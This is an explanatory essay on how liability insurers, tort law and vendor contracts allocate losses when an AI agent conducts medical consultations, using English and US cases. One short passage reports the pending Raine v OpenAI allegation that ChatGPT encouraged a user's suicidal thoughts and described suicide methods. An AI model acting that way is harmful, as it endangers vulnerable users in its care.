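# Professional indemnity and liability insurers as regulators of autonomous AI

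## How can an insurer decide what a business may do?

Professional indemnity insurance covers professionals against claims of negligent work. Doctors call it malpractice insurance, and much of US business calls it errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. Professionals buy it because a single claim can exceed everything they own, and many could not practise without it. The terms of the cover therefore shape how they work, including which tasks they can delegate.

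Those tasks can now go to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over several steps, such as a consultation or a prescription renewal, and can act without a person approving each step. A clinic that wants an agent to see patients needs the software and, in most places, some form of legal permission. It also needs liability insurance in case a patient sues. If no insurer will provide it, the clinic may have to drop the plan even where no law forbids it.

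### Negligence and the liability policy

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose the clinic's agent tells a woman with a blood clot in her leg that she has strained a muscle, and the clot travels to her lung. The clinic owed her a duty of care because she was its patient. It breached that duty if the consultation fell below the standard the law expects of competent practice. The breach caused her injury if, but for the mistake, she would have been treated in time. The damage is the injury, so she would have had no claim if a nurse had caught the mistake that afternoon. English lawyers expect to apply the same test when AI is involved. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on English law and new technology, reached that view in July 2026.

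Under a liability policy, the insurer promises to pay the damages and the cost of the defence. The defence is a substantial part of that promise. According to the National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025), legal costs on English claims that settled for £25,000 or less were 3.7 times the damages in 2024-25, and 48% of all settled claims ended with no damages. Successful claims over brain injuries in maternity care averaged £11.2 million, which few doctors or clinics could pay.

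The insurer pays only up to a set limit, and the policyholder usually pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible. The Kansas Legislature's *Professional liability insurance to be maintained by health care providers* (2023) requires most of the state's providers to carry limits of at least $500,000 for one claim and $1.5 million for a year's claims.

Many malpractice policies are "claims-made", which means that a claim falls under the policy in force when it arrives, not the one in force on the day of treatment. *What's the difference between claims made and occurrence?*, a guide from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, gives the example of a doctor who operates in August 2010 and faces a claim in 2013. An "occurrence" policy from 2010 would cover the doctor, but a claims-made policy that lapsed in 2011 would not, unless the doctor had bought "tail" cover for late claims.

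A clinic might run an AI agent for a year under a policy that never mentions AI, renew on terms that exclude AI, and then receive a claim about a consultation from the year before. Unless the exclusion does not apply to earlier work, the clinic pays that claim itself.

### Insurers, mutuals and state schemes

An indemnity body is any organisation that defends professionals and pays claims against them. A commercial insurer does this under a contract. It must pay if the policy wording covers the claim, and a court can force it to.

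A discretionary mutual belongs to its members and may help them, but has no contractual duty to do so. Britain's medical defence organisations have traditionally worked this way. The UK government's *Appropriate clinical negligence cover* (2022) sets out the official concerns about them: they have no legal obligation to hold enough reserves to meet claims, and no financial regulator supervises the indemnity they provide. Defenders of the mutuals told the government's consultation that discretion makes cover flexible, and that the cover has no cap or deductible. Refusals seem to be rare, but the Medical Defence Union declined to help large numbers of consultant obstetricians with old negligence claims, and reached a €45 million settlement with the Irish government in 2012, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

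A state scheme uses public money to cover liability for care that the state provides or buys. In England, a public body called NHS Resolution runs seven such schemes for the National Health Service (NHS). They cover hospital trusts and, since April 2019, the NHS work of general practitioners, but not private work. The surgeon Ian Paterson committed crimes against both NHS and private patients. His NHS patients received compensation through the state scheme, while some of his private patients struggled to get any.

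A new technology raises a different problem with each kind of body. A commercial policy written before AI agents existed probably neither includes nor excludes them, which insurers call silent cover, and the outcome of a dispute depends on the wording. A member of a mutual has weaker grounds for a dispute, because the mutual can decide whether to cover a claim after it arrives. The most a member can hope for is a clear statement in advance, and one British mutual, the Medical Protection Society, already excludes autonomous AI. Under a state scheme, cover depends largely on whose patient it was, so the same agent might be covered in an NHS practice but not in a private clinic.

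### Why professionals need cover at all

Doctors who practise with a licence in the UK must have cover appropriate to the nature and extent of the risks, under section 44C of the Medical Act 1983, *Indemnity arrangements*. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, can refuse or remove a licence for lack of cover. Its guidance, *Insurance, indemnity and medico-legal support for doctors*, asks for cover across "the full scope" of a doctor's practice. If a doctor's work includes running an AI agent and her indemnity body excludes AI agents, she arguably no longer has cover for all of her practice, which puts her licence at risk as well as her savings. The guidance does not mention AI, so this is an interpretation and not a settled rule.

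Kansas also ties cover to the licence, and the insurer must tell the licensing agency when a policy ends. If the insurer ends the policy, it must give that notice at least 30 days ahead.

Texas has no such law, according to the Texas Medical Board's *Does a physician have to have malpractice insurance?*, but many hospitals there require insurance before they let a doctor treat patients. TMLT adds that employers and the health plans that pay for care also require it. Private contracts in Texas therefore often require the insurance that Kansas requires for a licence. Business customers in other trades also routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove that they have cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

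### The insurer's levers

Legal scholars have catalogued what insurers do with this position. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count seven kinds of regulatory activity, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a similar list of tools. They are easiest to follow with one customer in view. Take a private clinic that wants an AI agent to hold 20,000 consultations a year, with doctors seeing only the patients whom the agent passes on. (The sums below are invented.)

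The insurer can refuse to cover the clinic at all, which would leave its human doctors uninsured as well as the AI agent. Most clinics would give up the agent to keep their doctors insured.

An exclusion is narrower. The insurer continues to cover the clinic, except for claims that arise from consultations by the agent. The clinic may still run the agent at its own risk, unless a licensing rule, hospital or client requires cover.

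The insurer can also offer cover with conditions. It might cover the agent only if a doctor reads every new prescription before it goes out, or only if the agent hands over every patient with chest pain. The insurer is then writing clinical procedure, which a clinic that wants the cover will follow.

An insurer can use its prices to influence what the clinic does without giving it instructions. Suppose the insurer expects two claims a year at an average of £50,000 each. Its expected cost is £100,000, and with expenses and a margin it asks for £130,000. The clinic goes ahead if the agent saves it £300,000 a year, but if the agent saves only £90,000, the premium stops the plan just as an exclusion would. If a doctor's check would halve the number of claims, the insurer can take at least £50,000 off the premium, and the clinic has a reason to add the check if it costs less than that.

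To price this way, the insurer has to know which clinics check and which do not. Otherwise it faces adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy cover and the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. A clinic whose agent would produce one claim every two years, an expected cost of £25,000, will not pay £130,000, but one whose agent would produce five claims a year will sign at once. The insurer loses money on the customers it attracts, raises the price, and drives off more of the careful ones. Application forms are long because underwriting, which means deciding whether to accept a risk, on what conditions and at what price, consists largely of telling these clinics apart.

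The deductible addresses moral hazard, which is the insured's weaker incentive to take care once the insurer bears the loss. If the clinic must pay the first £25,000 of each claim, it bears £50,000 of the expected £100,000 and has a reason to prevent mistakes. That incentive is stronger for small claims than for large ones. According to National Audit Office figures, nearly half of English claims end with no damages and about another quarter with £25,000 or less, so a deductible of that size on damages would leave the clinic to pay most successful small claims itself. But £25,000 is a negligible share of a multimillion-pound claim, so the clinic's incentive to prevent such a serious injury has to come from somewhere else.

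Insurers also inspect and advise. The clinic's insurer could read a sample of the agent's transcripts, test it with made-up patients, or suggest a better rule for passing cases to a doctor. Unlike any single clinic, the insurer sees the claims of all its customers, so it can warn one about a mistake it has just paid for at another.

The insurer's last lever is to refuse to pay after a patient has been harmed. Suppose it made the doctor's check a condition of cover, and its investigators find that the doctors approved prescriptions fifty at a time without opening them. The insurer may then reject the claim. Other clinics will take notice, but this one must pay the damages itself, and if it cannot, the patient goes uncompensated. For that reason, lawmakers who make cover compulsory sometimes limit the insurer's power to refuse. In Kansas, every malpractice policy counts as providing the cover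 that the statute requires, even if its wording omits or contradicts that cover.

Some of what insurers do affects more than the individual customer. Trout's list includes research into safer technology and lobbying for stricter rules. CSIS points out that fire insurance underwriters founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896; states and cities still write its model codes into law.

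### The tankers of 2012

A customer refused by one insurer can try another, but if all insurers refuse at once, the customer cannot get cover. This happened in 2012 to ships that carried Iranian oil.

Shipowners insure against spills, collisions and injuries through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutual insurers that they own. The Insurance Journal's *China P&I Club to Stop Indemnity Coverage for Tankers with Iran Oil* (2012) reported that the clubs of a single association covered 95% of the world's tankers. In the same article, a Chinese industry official put the sum at stake at about $1 billion a tanker, too much for any one company. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil terminals require ships that dock there to carry this insurance.

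In March 2012 the European Union banned the import of Iranian crude. Article 11 of *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* (2012) also prohibited insurance for its transport. In *Iran Sanctions* (2012), West P&I, one of the mutual clubs that insure shipowners against liability, told its members that from 1 July it would cover no voyage carrying Iranian crude, wherever the cargo was bound. Shipowners from outside the EU could still lawfully carry the oil on voyages outside the EU, and the club advised them to find another insurer or a state guarantee.

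Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) called the insurance measures "particularly effective" because they also forced Asian customers to halt imports temporarily. It is hard to say how much of the fall these measures caused, because the EU had stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States and the EU had cut Iran off from much of the financial system.

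Two details of the episode carry over to AI. First, nervous insurers went further than the ban required. The Insurance Journal (2012) reported that two European insurers had dropped tankers that only stored Iranian oil, although the sanctions did not bar them from covering such ships. A director of one insurer's managers wrote that the shipowner had breached "the spirit if not the wording" of the rules. Second, a government could replace the cover that insurers withdrew. Japan's parliament approved state cover of up to $7.6 billion for each tanker on its way to Japan, the Daily Excelsior's *Japan passes law to insure Iran oil imports* reported that June.

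CSIS begins its argument about AI with the tankers. The comparison is good evidence of what a lack of insurance can do, but we can learn little from it about insurers' own judgment, because the European clubs were obeying a law. The American insurers that have begun to exclude AI are acting on their own view of the risk.

### How far the word "regulator" fits

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and holds that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity without insurance is "effectively prohibited". This overstates insurers' current influence. The same paper reports general agreement that most existing business policies still cover AI, so insurers have yet to use much of this power. They also have less power over businesses that can cover their own losses. Kansas lets some providers insure themselves, and a large hospital group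 or technology company can often absorb losses that a small clinic cannot.

An insurer also lacks most of what makes a regulator legitimate. No legislature gave it the task, and it need not hold a hearing or weigh the interests of people who are not its customers. If the clinic's agent would catch ten illnesses that doctors miss and cause one lawsuit, a public regulator might well approve it. An insurer decides based on its own losses, so it would count the lawsuit but would count the ten illnesses only if it would otherwise have paid claims for missing them. State insurance commissioners do not fill this gap. They oversee solvency and consumer protection, and CSIS notes that they do not generally direct which risks insurers take on.

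An insurer's power over a business does not necessarily make that business safer. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, distinguishes the two. The "regulation thesis" in this literature is the narrower claim that taking out insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, and scholars dispute how often that happens.

Finally, governments can overrule or replace insurers. By 2017 the cost of indemnity was putting people off general practice in England, and ministers also worried that a mutual might use its discretion to refuse to pay, leaving a doctor and a patient with nothing. In 2019 the state took over cover for general practitioners' NHS work.

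## Who is legally responsible when an AI agent conducts a consultation?

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so before it can price cover for an AI agent, it needs to know whom an injured patient could sue and for what. Suppose a private clinic in England lets an agent conduct consultations without a doctor or nurse reviewing them. One evening, a 54-year-old man opens the clinic's app because his chest feels tight. The agent asks him a dozen questions, diagnoses acid reflux and recommends an antacid. Early the next morning he has a heart attack, and he survives with permanent damage to his heart.

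He cannot sue the agent, because software is not a legal person. He can sue the clinic, the doctor who supervises the service and the company that built the agent. No court in England or the United States seems to have decided a claim like his yet. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, give the fullest guide to how an English court might approach one. Their text is the Legal Statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. It binds no court, but the taskforce's chairman is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (He sat on the expert group behind the new one.)

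### Vicarious liability

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Under English law, someone must have committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence), that person must have been the defendant's employee or in a relationship much like employment, and the wrong must be closely connected with the work. If a nurse on the clinic's staff had taken the man's history and carelessly attributed his pain to reflux, the clinic would be liable, however well it had trained her.

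The agent did the nurse's job, but it cannot commit a tort, because only a legal person can owe a duty of care. Without a tort, the clinic cannot be vicariously liable. The taskforce took this view in its draft and kept it in the final version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

The barrister Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the clinic does answer for employees who are careless with the AI. Suppose a manager had switched off the rule that refers patients with chest pain to a doctor, because the queue for doctors had grown too long. The manager would probably have been negligent, and the clinic would be liable. The man's lawyers will therefore look for an employee whose carelessness caused the mistake, but they will find fewer people to blame if the clinic has automated more of the work.

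### Non-delegable duty

A business that carefully chooses a competent contractor is not usually liable if the contractor is negligent. In a few exceptional cases, the law holds a defendant to its duty no matter who does the work. The Supreme Court set out the test for these cases in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which concerned a schoolgirl who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor.

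The test has five parts. First, the claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who depends on the defendant's protection. Second, the claimant was already in the defendant's care, independently of the negligent act. Third, the claimant has no control over how the defendant does its job. Fourth, the defendant has handed over a function that is integral to its duty. Fifth, whoever took on that function performed it negligently. Deka Chambers' *Briefing Medical Law December 2021* (2021) adds that the court must also think it fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Hospitals are the standard example, although the Supreme Court's comments about them were not part of its ruling.

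Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the taskforce's draft did not mention these duties. The final version does, and gives the example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool with a defect that harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. It must pay the patient and can then try to recover some of the money from the developer. Mishcon de Reya report that the trust would probably be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

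A private clinic that sells consultations has surely taken on responsibility for diagnosis too. It also has a contract with the patient, which under English consumer law includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. The clinic is still bound by that promise when another person or an AI agent does the work.

The last part of the *Woodland* test is harder to apply because it requires negligence by whoever performed the function, and an AI agent cannot be negligent. If the developer had seen the agent miss heart attacks in tests and released it anyway, the developer was negligent and the clinic pays. But if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still made the mistake, then on a strict reading of *Woodland* nobody has been negligent and the man gets nothing. On a broader reading, which Mishcon de Reya's summary seems to favour, the clinic is liable because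 it owed him a competent consultation and did not give him one.

A court will have to choose between these readings. The choice matters a good deal to an insurer because, under the broad reading, the clinic pays for every substandard consultation that injures someone, even if nobody was careless. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, stress that non-delegable duties are rare and describe them narrowly, as liability for another party's negligence.

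The duty also falls only on the body that took the patient on. Deka Chambers' *Outsourcing of NHS services* (2020) reports *JMH v Akramy*, a High Court decision about a patient who suffered severe brain injuries after visiting an out-of-hours clinic that a private company ran for the NHS. The court held that the NHS body that commissioned the service owed the patient no non-delegable duty. If the NHS paid a company to run AI consultations, an injured patient might likewise have to sue the company, and might recover only as much as its assets and insurance could cover.

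### The clinic's own negligence

The man can also argue that the clinic itself was careless. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce suggests looking at the decisions that allowed a bad output as well as the output itself. That advice concerns false statements by chatbots, but it fits a consultation well. Mandagere says a court would examine how the AI was tested and deployed, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select it, and whether using AI was reasonable at all.

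In this case the court might ask whether the clinic bought a system tested on patients or adapted a general chatbot. It might also ask whether anyone tested the agent before launch on made-up patients whose heart attacks felt like indigestion, and whether the agent had to refer patients with chest pain to a human. For the period after launch, it might ask whether anyone read a sample of the transcripts or found out what happened to the patients the agent reassured. A person made each of these decisions, so a court can compare them with what a careful clinic would have done.

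Doctors have long known that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, so a clinic that let its agent decide between the two alone, with no route to an electrocardiogram (ECG), would struggle to find an expert to defend it. Mandagere notes, however, that the negligence claim might fail if the agent had erred in a way that a reasonable programmer would have found hard to predict.

In the Legal Statement, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this sentence in the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether a later event breaks the link between a careless act and the injury. The man therefore still has to prove that somebody was careless, unless he can rely on the non-delegable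 duty, though an underwriter could easily misread the sentence as imposing liability without fault. The taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves matches with a small boy and he burns down a barn, the adult cannot usually escape liability by saying that the boy chose to strike them. In the same way, the clinic cannot escape liability by saying that the agent made its own decision.

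### The supervising doctor

English courts judge doctors by the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this body's opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects the test to stay central when AI is involved.

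If the supervising doctor had read the transcript and approved the diagnosis of reflux, a court would ask whether a competent doctor would have approved it from the same transcript. It would also consider whether the supervising doctor understood what the agent was bad at. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. If she had kept such a record, she could show it to the court.

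In the man's case, the doctor never saw the transcript, so he has to attack the system of supervision she accepted. If she read only one consultation in every fifty, for example, his claim against her would depend on whether a responsible body of supervising doctors would have accepted that too. Few doctors have done this work for long, so both sides could probably find experts to support them, and guidance from regulators would carry more weight than usual. If her supervision was reasonable and the agent was wrong, the claim against her fails. Clyde & Co call this the more difficult scenario, because the patient then has to consider a claim against the companies that developed or supplied the tool.

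A doctor can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who fails to use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. Mills & Reeve add an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of similar transactions, and a solicitor who never suggests an AI-assisted tool to a client with masses of documents to review.

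In the reverse of the chest-pain case, a doctor takes the history herself and diagnoses reflux, and the patient argues that she should have checked her conclusion with an AI system. For now he would probably lose, because responsible doctors still work without one. That defence gets weaker as the tools improve and spread, and one day it may no longer withstand logical analysis. Even then, he would have to show that the AI would have caught his particular heart attack, and a good average score would not prove that. An indemnity body that tells its members to avoid AI protects them from claims over its use, but risks exposing them to claims like this one.

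### The developer

The company that built the agent for medical use is more likely to be liable than the company that supplied the general-purpose model underneath it. In Whittaker's summary, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a foundation model (a large general model on which others build products) is mostly not liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough.

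Mandagere gives the taskforce's example of software that reads scans, whose developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The taskforce cites a 1995 Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning*, on how liability might be split between a doctor and a supplier. The developer of our clinic's agent cannot say that it expected a doctor to catch the mistake, because it sold the agent to work without one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce says that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

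A pending Californian case, *Raine v OpenAI*, is against the maker of a general-purpose model. The claimants argue that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts and told him about suicide methods, and that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that the chatbot advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

The man would not have to prove carelessness under product liability law, but that law probably does not apply to the agent. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, which are unlikely to include pure software but might include a scanner with built-in AI. The Law Commission is reviewing whether the Act should cover software.

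### American law

American employers are liable for their employees' torts under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, which is close to English vicarious liability and is hard to apply to software for the same reason. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an "AI agent" cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

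Many states also recognise corporate negligence, under which a hospital owes certain duties directly to patients. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four: to keep premises and equipment safe, to select and retain competent doctors, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. The court was thinking of human doctors, but a patient's lawyer could apply the same duties to an AI agent by asking how the clinic selected it, who oversaw it and what rules it ran under. The evidence would be much the same as in an English claim that the clinic itself was careless.

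In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should treat an AI program as if it were an agent and hold its conduct to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Much of the law depends on what a wrongdoer intended, and they worry that people could escape liability by using AI programs, which have no intentions in the human sense. Under their approach, responsibility would pass to the program's principal, which here is the clinic. People and companies could also be liable for training or supervising a program badly, or for hosting one that creates foreseeable risks for its users.

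They add that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. This is the most persuasive part of the argument. If a clinic were liable for a careless nurse but not for an equally bad consultation by software, it could shed liability by replacing the nurse with software, and the patient would be no better off.

In England, the non-delegable duty could produce the same result, at least on the broad reading. The two approaches differ from ordinary negligence only when the clinic was careful. A clinic that bought a well-tested agent, set sensible limits on it and monitored it closely would defeat a claim that it had itself been negligent. But under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, it would still be liable if the agent's consultation fell below the standard for a human one.

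However, they do not always compare AI to a human. When they discuss chatbots that invent crimes and attribute them to real people, they reject the analogy with a careless journalist and compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, so the question becomes whether the designers took reasonable care. They do not discuss medical consultations, but a defendant could quote that passage to argue that an AI agent should not be compared to a doctor either.

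Some scholars would rather make AI systems legal persons, so that the systems themselves could owe the duty. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, respond that attributing the AI's conduct to people and firms already achieves the proposal's practical aims. They seem right from an injured patient's perspective, because a legal person with no money is not worth suing, so somebody would have to fund or insure it.

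### Moffatt and Mobley

Two North American cases come up in nearly every discussion of AI liability, and neither is about medicine.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline gave no discount after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt damages of C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

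Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

This was a final decision on the merits, but it is a weak precedent. Moffatt represented himself and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal could not assess how well the chatbot had been tested. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care because the answer was wrong and customers had no reason to check one page of the site against another. A court that applied the same reasoning to our clinic would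 come close to making it liable for any wrong answer. But in a large claim over a heart attack, the clinic's insurer would send lawyers and expert witnesses, who would present detailed evidence about testing.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a larger case and still undecided. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software helps employers screen job applicants, alleging that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California let claims go forward on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The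 "agent" here is Workday the company, and the court did not hold that software can be an agent.

On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally certified the age claim as a collective action. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says this opened the claim to perhaps millions of applicants. An order of 22 June 2026 went further on liability, rejecting Workday's argument that under California's employment law it could be liable only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that the judge held a company directly liable for its own part in regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. This was again a ruling on whether the claims could proceed, and nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminated.

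More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

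An injured patient's lawyer might use the idea of delegation from *Mobley* to argue that a clinic that lets a developer's system conduct whole consultations has handed over a doctor's traditional function, so the developer should owe a doctor's duty. But *Mobley* rests on employment statutes that extend to an employer's agents, and malpractice law would need a separate legal basis for imposing that duty.

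### What counts as a competent consultation?

The *Bolam* test compares doctors with other doctors. AI agents have no profession, so a court cannot compare one with a responsible body of its peers. Clyde & Co report that the taskforce holds reasonable care to be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Under that approach, a judge could plausibly either compare the consultation with the one a competent doctor would have given or ask whether people chose, built and ran the system with reasonable care.

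These two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose that, of every 1,000 heart attacks that start out looking like something milder, family doctors miss 20. Three of those misses are negligent, and the rest are cases so unusual that any competent doctor might have missed them. The agent misses only 10, but five of those are cases that no competent doctor would have missed. These figures are invented, but a system could plausibly be better on average and still make occasional strange errors. If the court compares the agent's consultations with a competent doctor's, the clinic loses five claims instead of three, although it has halved the number of missed heart attacks. If the court looks at how people chose and ran the system, the clinic may lose none, because it picked the safer option.

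A patient can argue in one claim both that the clinic breached a non-delegable duty and that it was careless. The court would examine the consultation itself for the first argument and the conduct of the people at the clinic for the second. An insurer has to allow for either, and the first is more expensive, so a cautious underwriter could charge more to cover the agent than the doctors, even while believing the agent is safer.

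### Proving that the mistake caused the injury

The man must prove that he would probably have avoided the injury but for the carelessness. Part of the proof is ordinary medical evidence from cardiologists about whether treatment that evening would have saved his heart muscle. They assess this the same way whether a doctor or an agent sent him home.

How hard the rest is to prove depends on what the clinic did wrong. If it should have had a rule that sent every patient with chest pain to a doctor, the proof is fairly simple, because a doctor would then have spoken to him that evening. The proof is much harder if he argues that the clinic should have tested the agent more or kept it up to date. Suppose the clinic neglected an update that would have reduced how often the agent called the pain reflux from 10 in every 100 cases like his to 6. The update would have prevented four in every ten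 of these mistakes, so there is a 60% chance that the agent would have made the mistake in his case anyway. If a court reasoned from these figures alone, he would lose, and so would everyone else in his position, although the clinic's carelessness certainly injured some of them. If the update would have reduced the number to 4 instead, they would all recover full compensation.

The taskforce thinks that experts can fill some gaps by experiment, such as by rerunning the conversation with different inputs. That works only if somebody has kept the transcript, the settings and the version of the model. Companies replace their models often, and a patient may sue years later. If the clinic or the developer failed to keep records it should have kept, the court may judge the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. English lawyers call this claimant benevolence. It comes from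 *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where a shipowner had failed to measure the noise in which a seaman worked.

An exception to the "but for" rule might also help. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust at several employers, and scientists could not tell whose dust had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that an employer had materially increased the risk. That approach would save the claim of the man in the update example, and the taskforce suggests that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to approach causation differently. But he could not rely on it, because the Lords left standing their own 1988 decision in *Wilsher*, in which they refused to relax the rule for a premature baby whose blindness had several possible causes, one of them a hospital's mistake with oxygen. Judges have since kept *Fairchild* within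 narrow limits.

The other exception, material contribution to damage, fits medicine better and already applies in some clinical negligence claims. The taskforce gives the example of two waste plants, one staffed by humans and one run by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. A medical equivalent would be a patient whose care is delayed first by the agent and then by a careless hospital, when doctors cannot say that either delay alone would have caused the damage. The taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why the rule should not cover AI.

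Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce considers causation no more difficult here than in cases without AI. According to the Law Gazette, the taskforce also conceded that "liability gaps" may emerge when autonomous systems make the decisions. These positions are compatible, because the same gap already affects a patient whose hospital carelessly skipped a test that catches four cases in ten. AI could increase the number of patients affected, because one neglected update affects everyone who uses the agent.

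### When no clinician saw the patient

If a doctor had spoken to the man and relied on the agent's advice, he could have brought a familiar claim against her, and her employer would have been liable for her. Because no doctor spoke to him, he has to base his claim on decisions that people made months earlier, or persuade a court that the clinic owed him a competent consultation whether a person or an AI agent conducted it.

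In some respects his position is better. The clinic should have every word of the consultation, whereas a doctor would have had a few lines of notes and a fading memory. Neither the clinic nor the developer can argue that a doctor ought to have caught the mistake. They also can't excuse the agent on the ground that it could not see he was grey and sweating, because a competent doctor on the telephone would still have sent him for an ECG. If the agent told him to call an ambulance if the pain spread, and he ignored that advice, the court could reduce his damages for contributory negligence. But Mills & Reeve note that courts are less likely to find such fault in people who use AI outside business.

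The loss therefore falls mainly on the clinic as an organisation. Its doctors' personal malpractice cover may not help, because none of them treated the patient and perhaps none was negligent. The clinic needs cover in its own name, with wording broad enough to include a consultation that no professional conducted.

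## How do contracts and statutes move the loss between professional, deployer and developer?

A patient injured by an AI agent will usually sue the clinic first, because the clinic took him on and is easy to find. The clinic is the deployer, the business that uses the system in its own service. It can decide which patients the agent sees and when a doctor takes over, but it cannot retrain the model. If the mistake came from the model, the developer was better placed to prevent it. Whether the developer pays depends on its contract with the clinic and on whether the law gives the patient a practical way to sue the developer directly.

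### What the clinic can recover from its vendor

Suppose a clinic pays a vendor $60,000 a year for an AI agent, and a patient wins $2 million for an injury the agent caused. The clinic pays the patient and seeks reimbursement from the vendor.

The first obstacle is the liability cap. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, and CSIS quoted the same limit later that year. Under this cap, the clinic recovers at most $60,000, or 3% of the claim, and it or its insurer bears the other $1.94 million.

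The clinic could easily recover less. If the injury happened two months after the clinic signed up, it would have paid only $10,000, and that would be the limit. The cap also applies to the whole agreement, not to each patient, so if the same fault injured five people, the clinic would still recover no more than $60,000 in total.

Even to recover an amount below the cap, the clinic must show that the vendor broke the contract or is otherwise liable to it, and OpenAI supplies its services "as is", without promising that the output will be accurate. The May 2025 agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but supplying a model that sometimes mistakes a heart attack for reflux is unlikely to count as either.

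Vendors promise to cover some claims in full. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer and pay any judgment, if someone alleges that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. OpenAI makes a similar promise, and neither contract's liability cap applies to it. The vendor might therefore pay a publisher's whole claim if the agent copied a textbook paragraph into its advice, but the indemnity would not apply if the paragraph was wrong and following it injured the patient. Anthropic's cap expressly extends to negligence and strict product liability.

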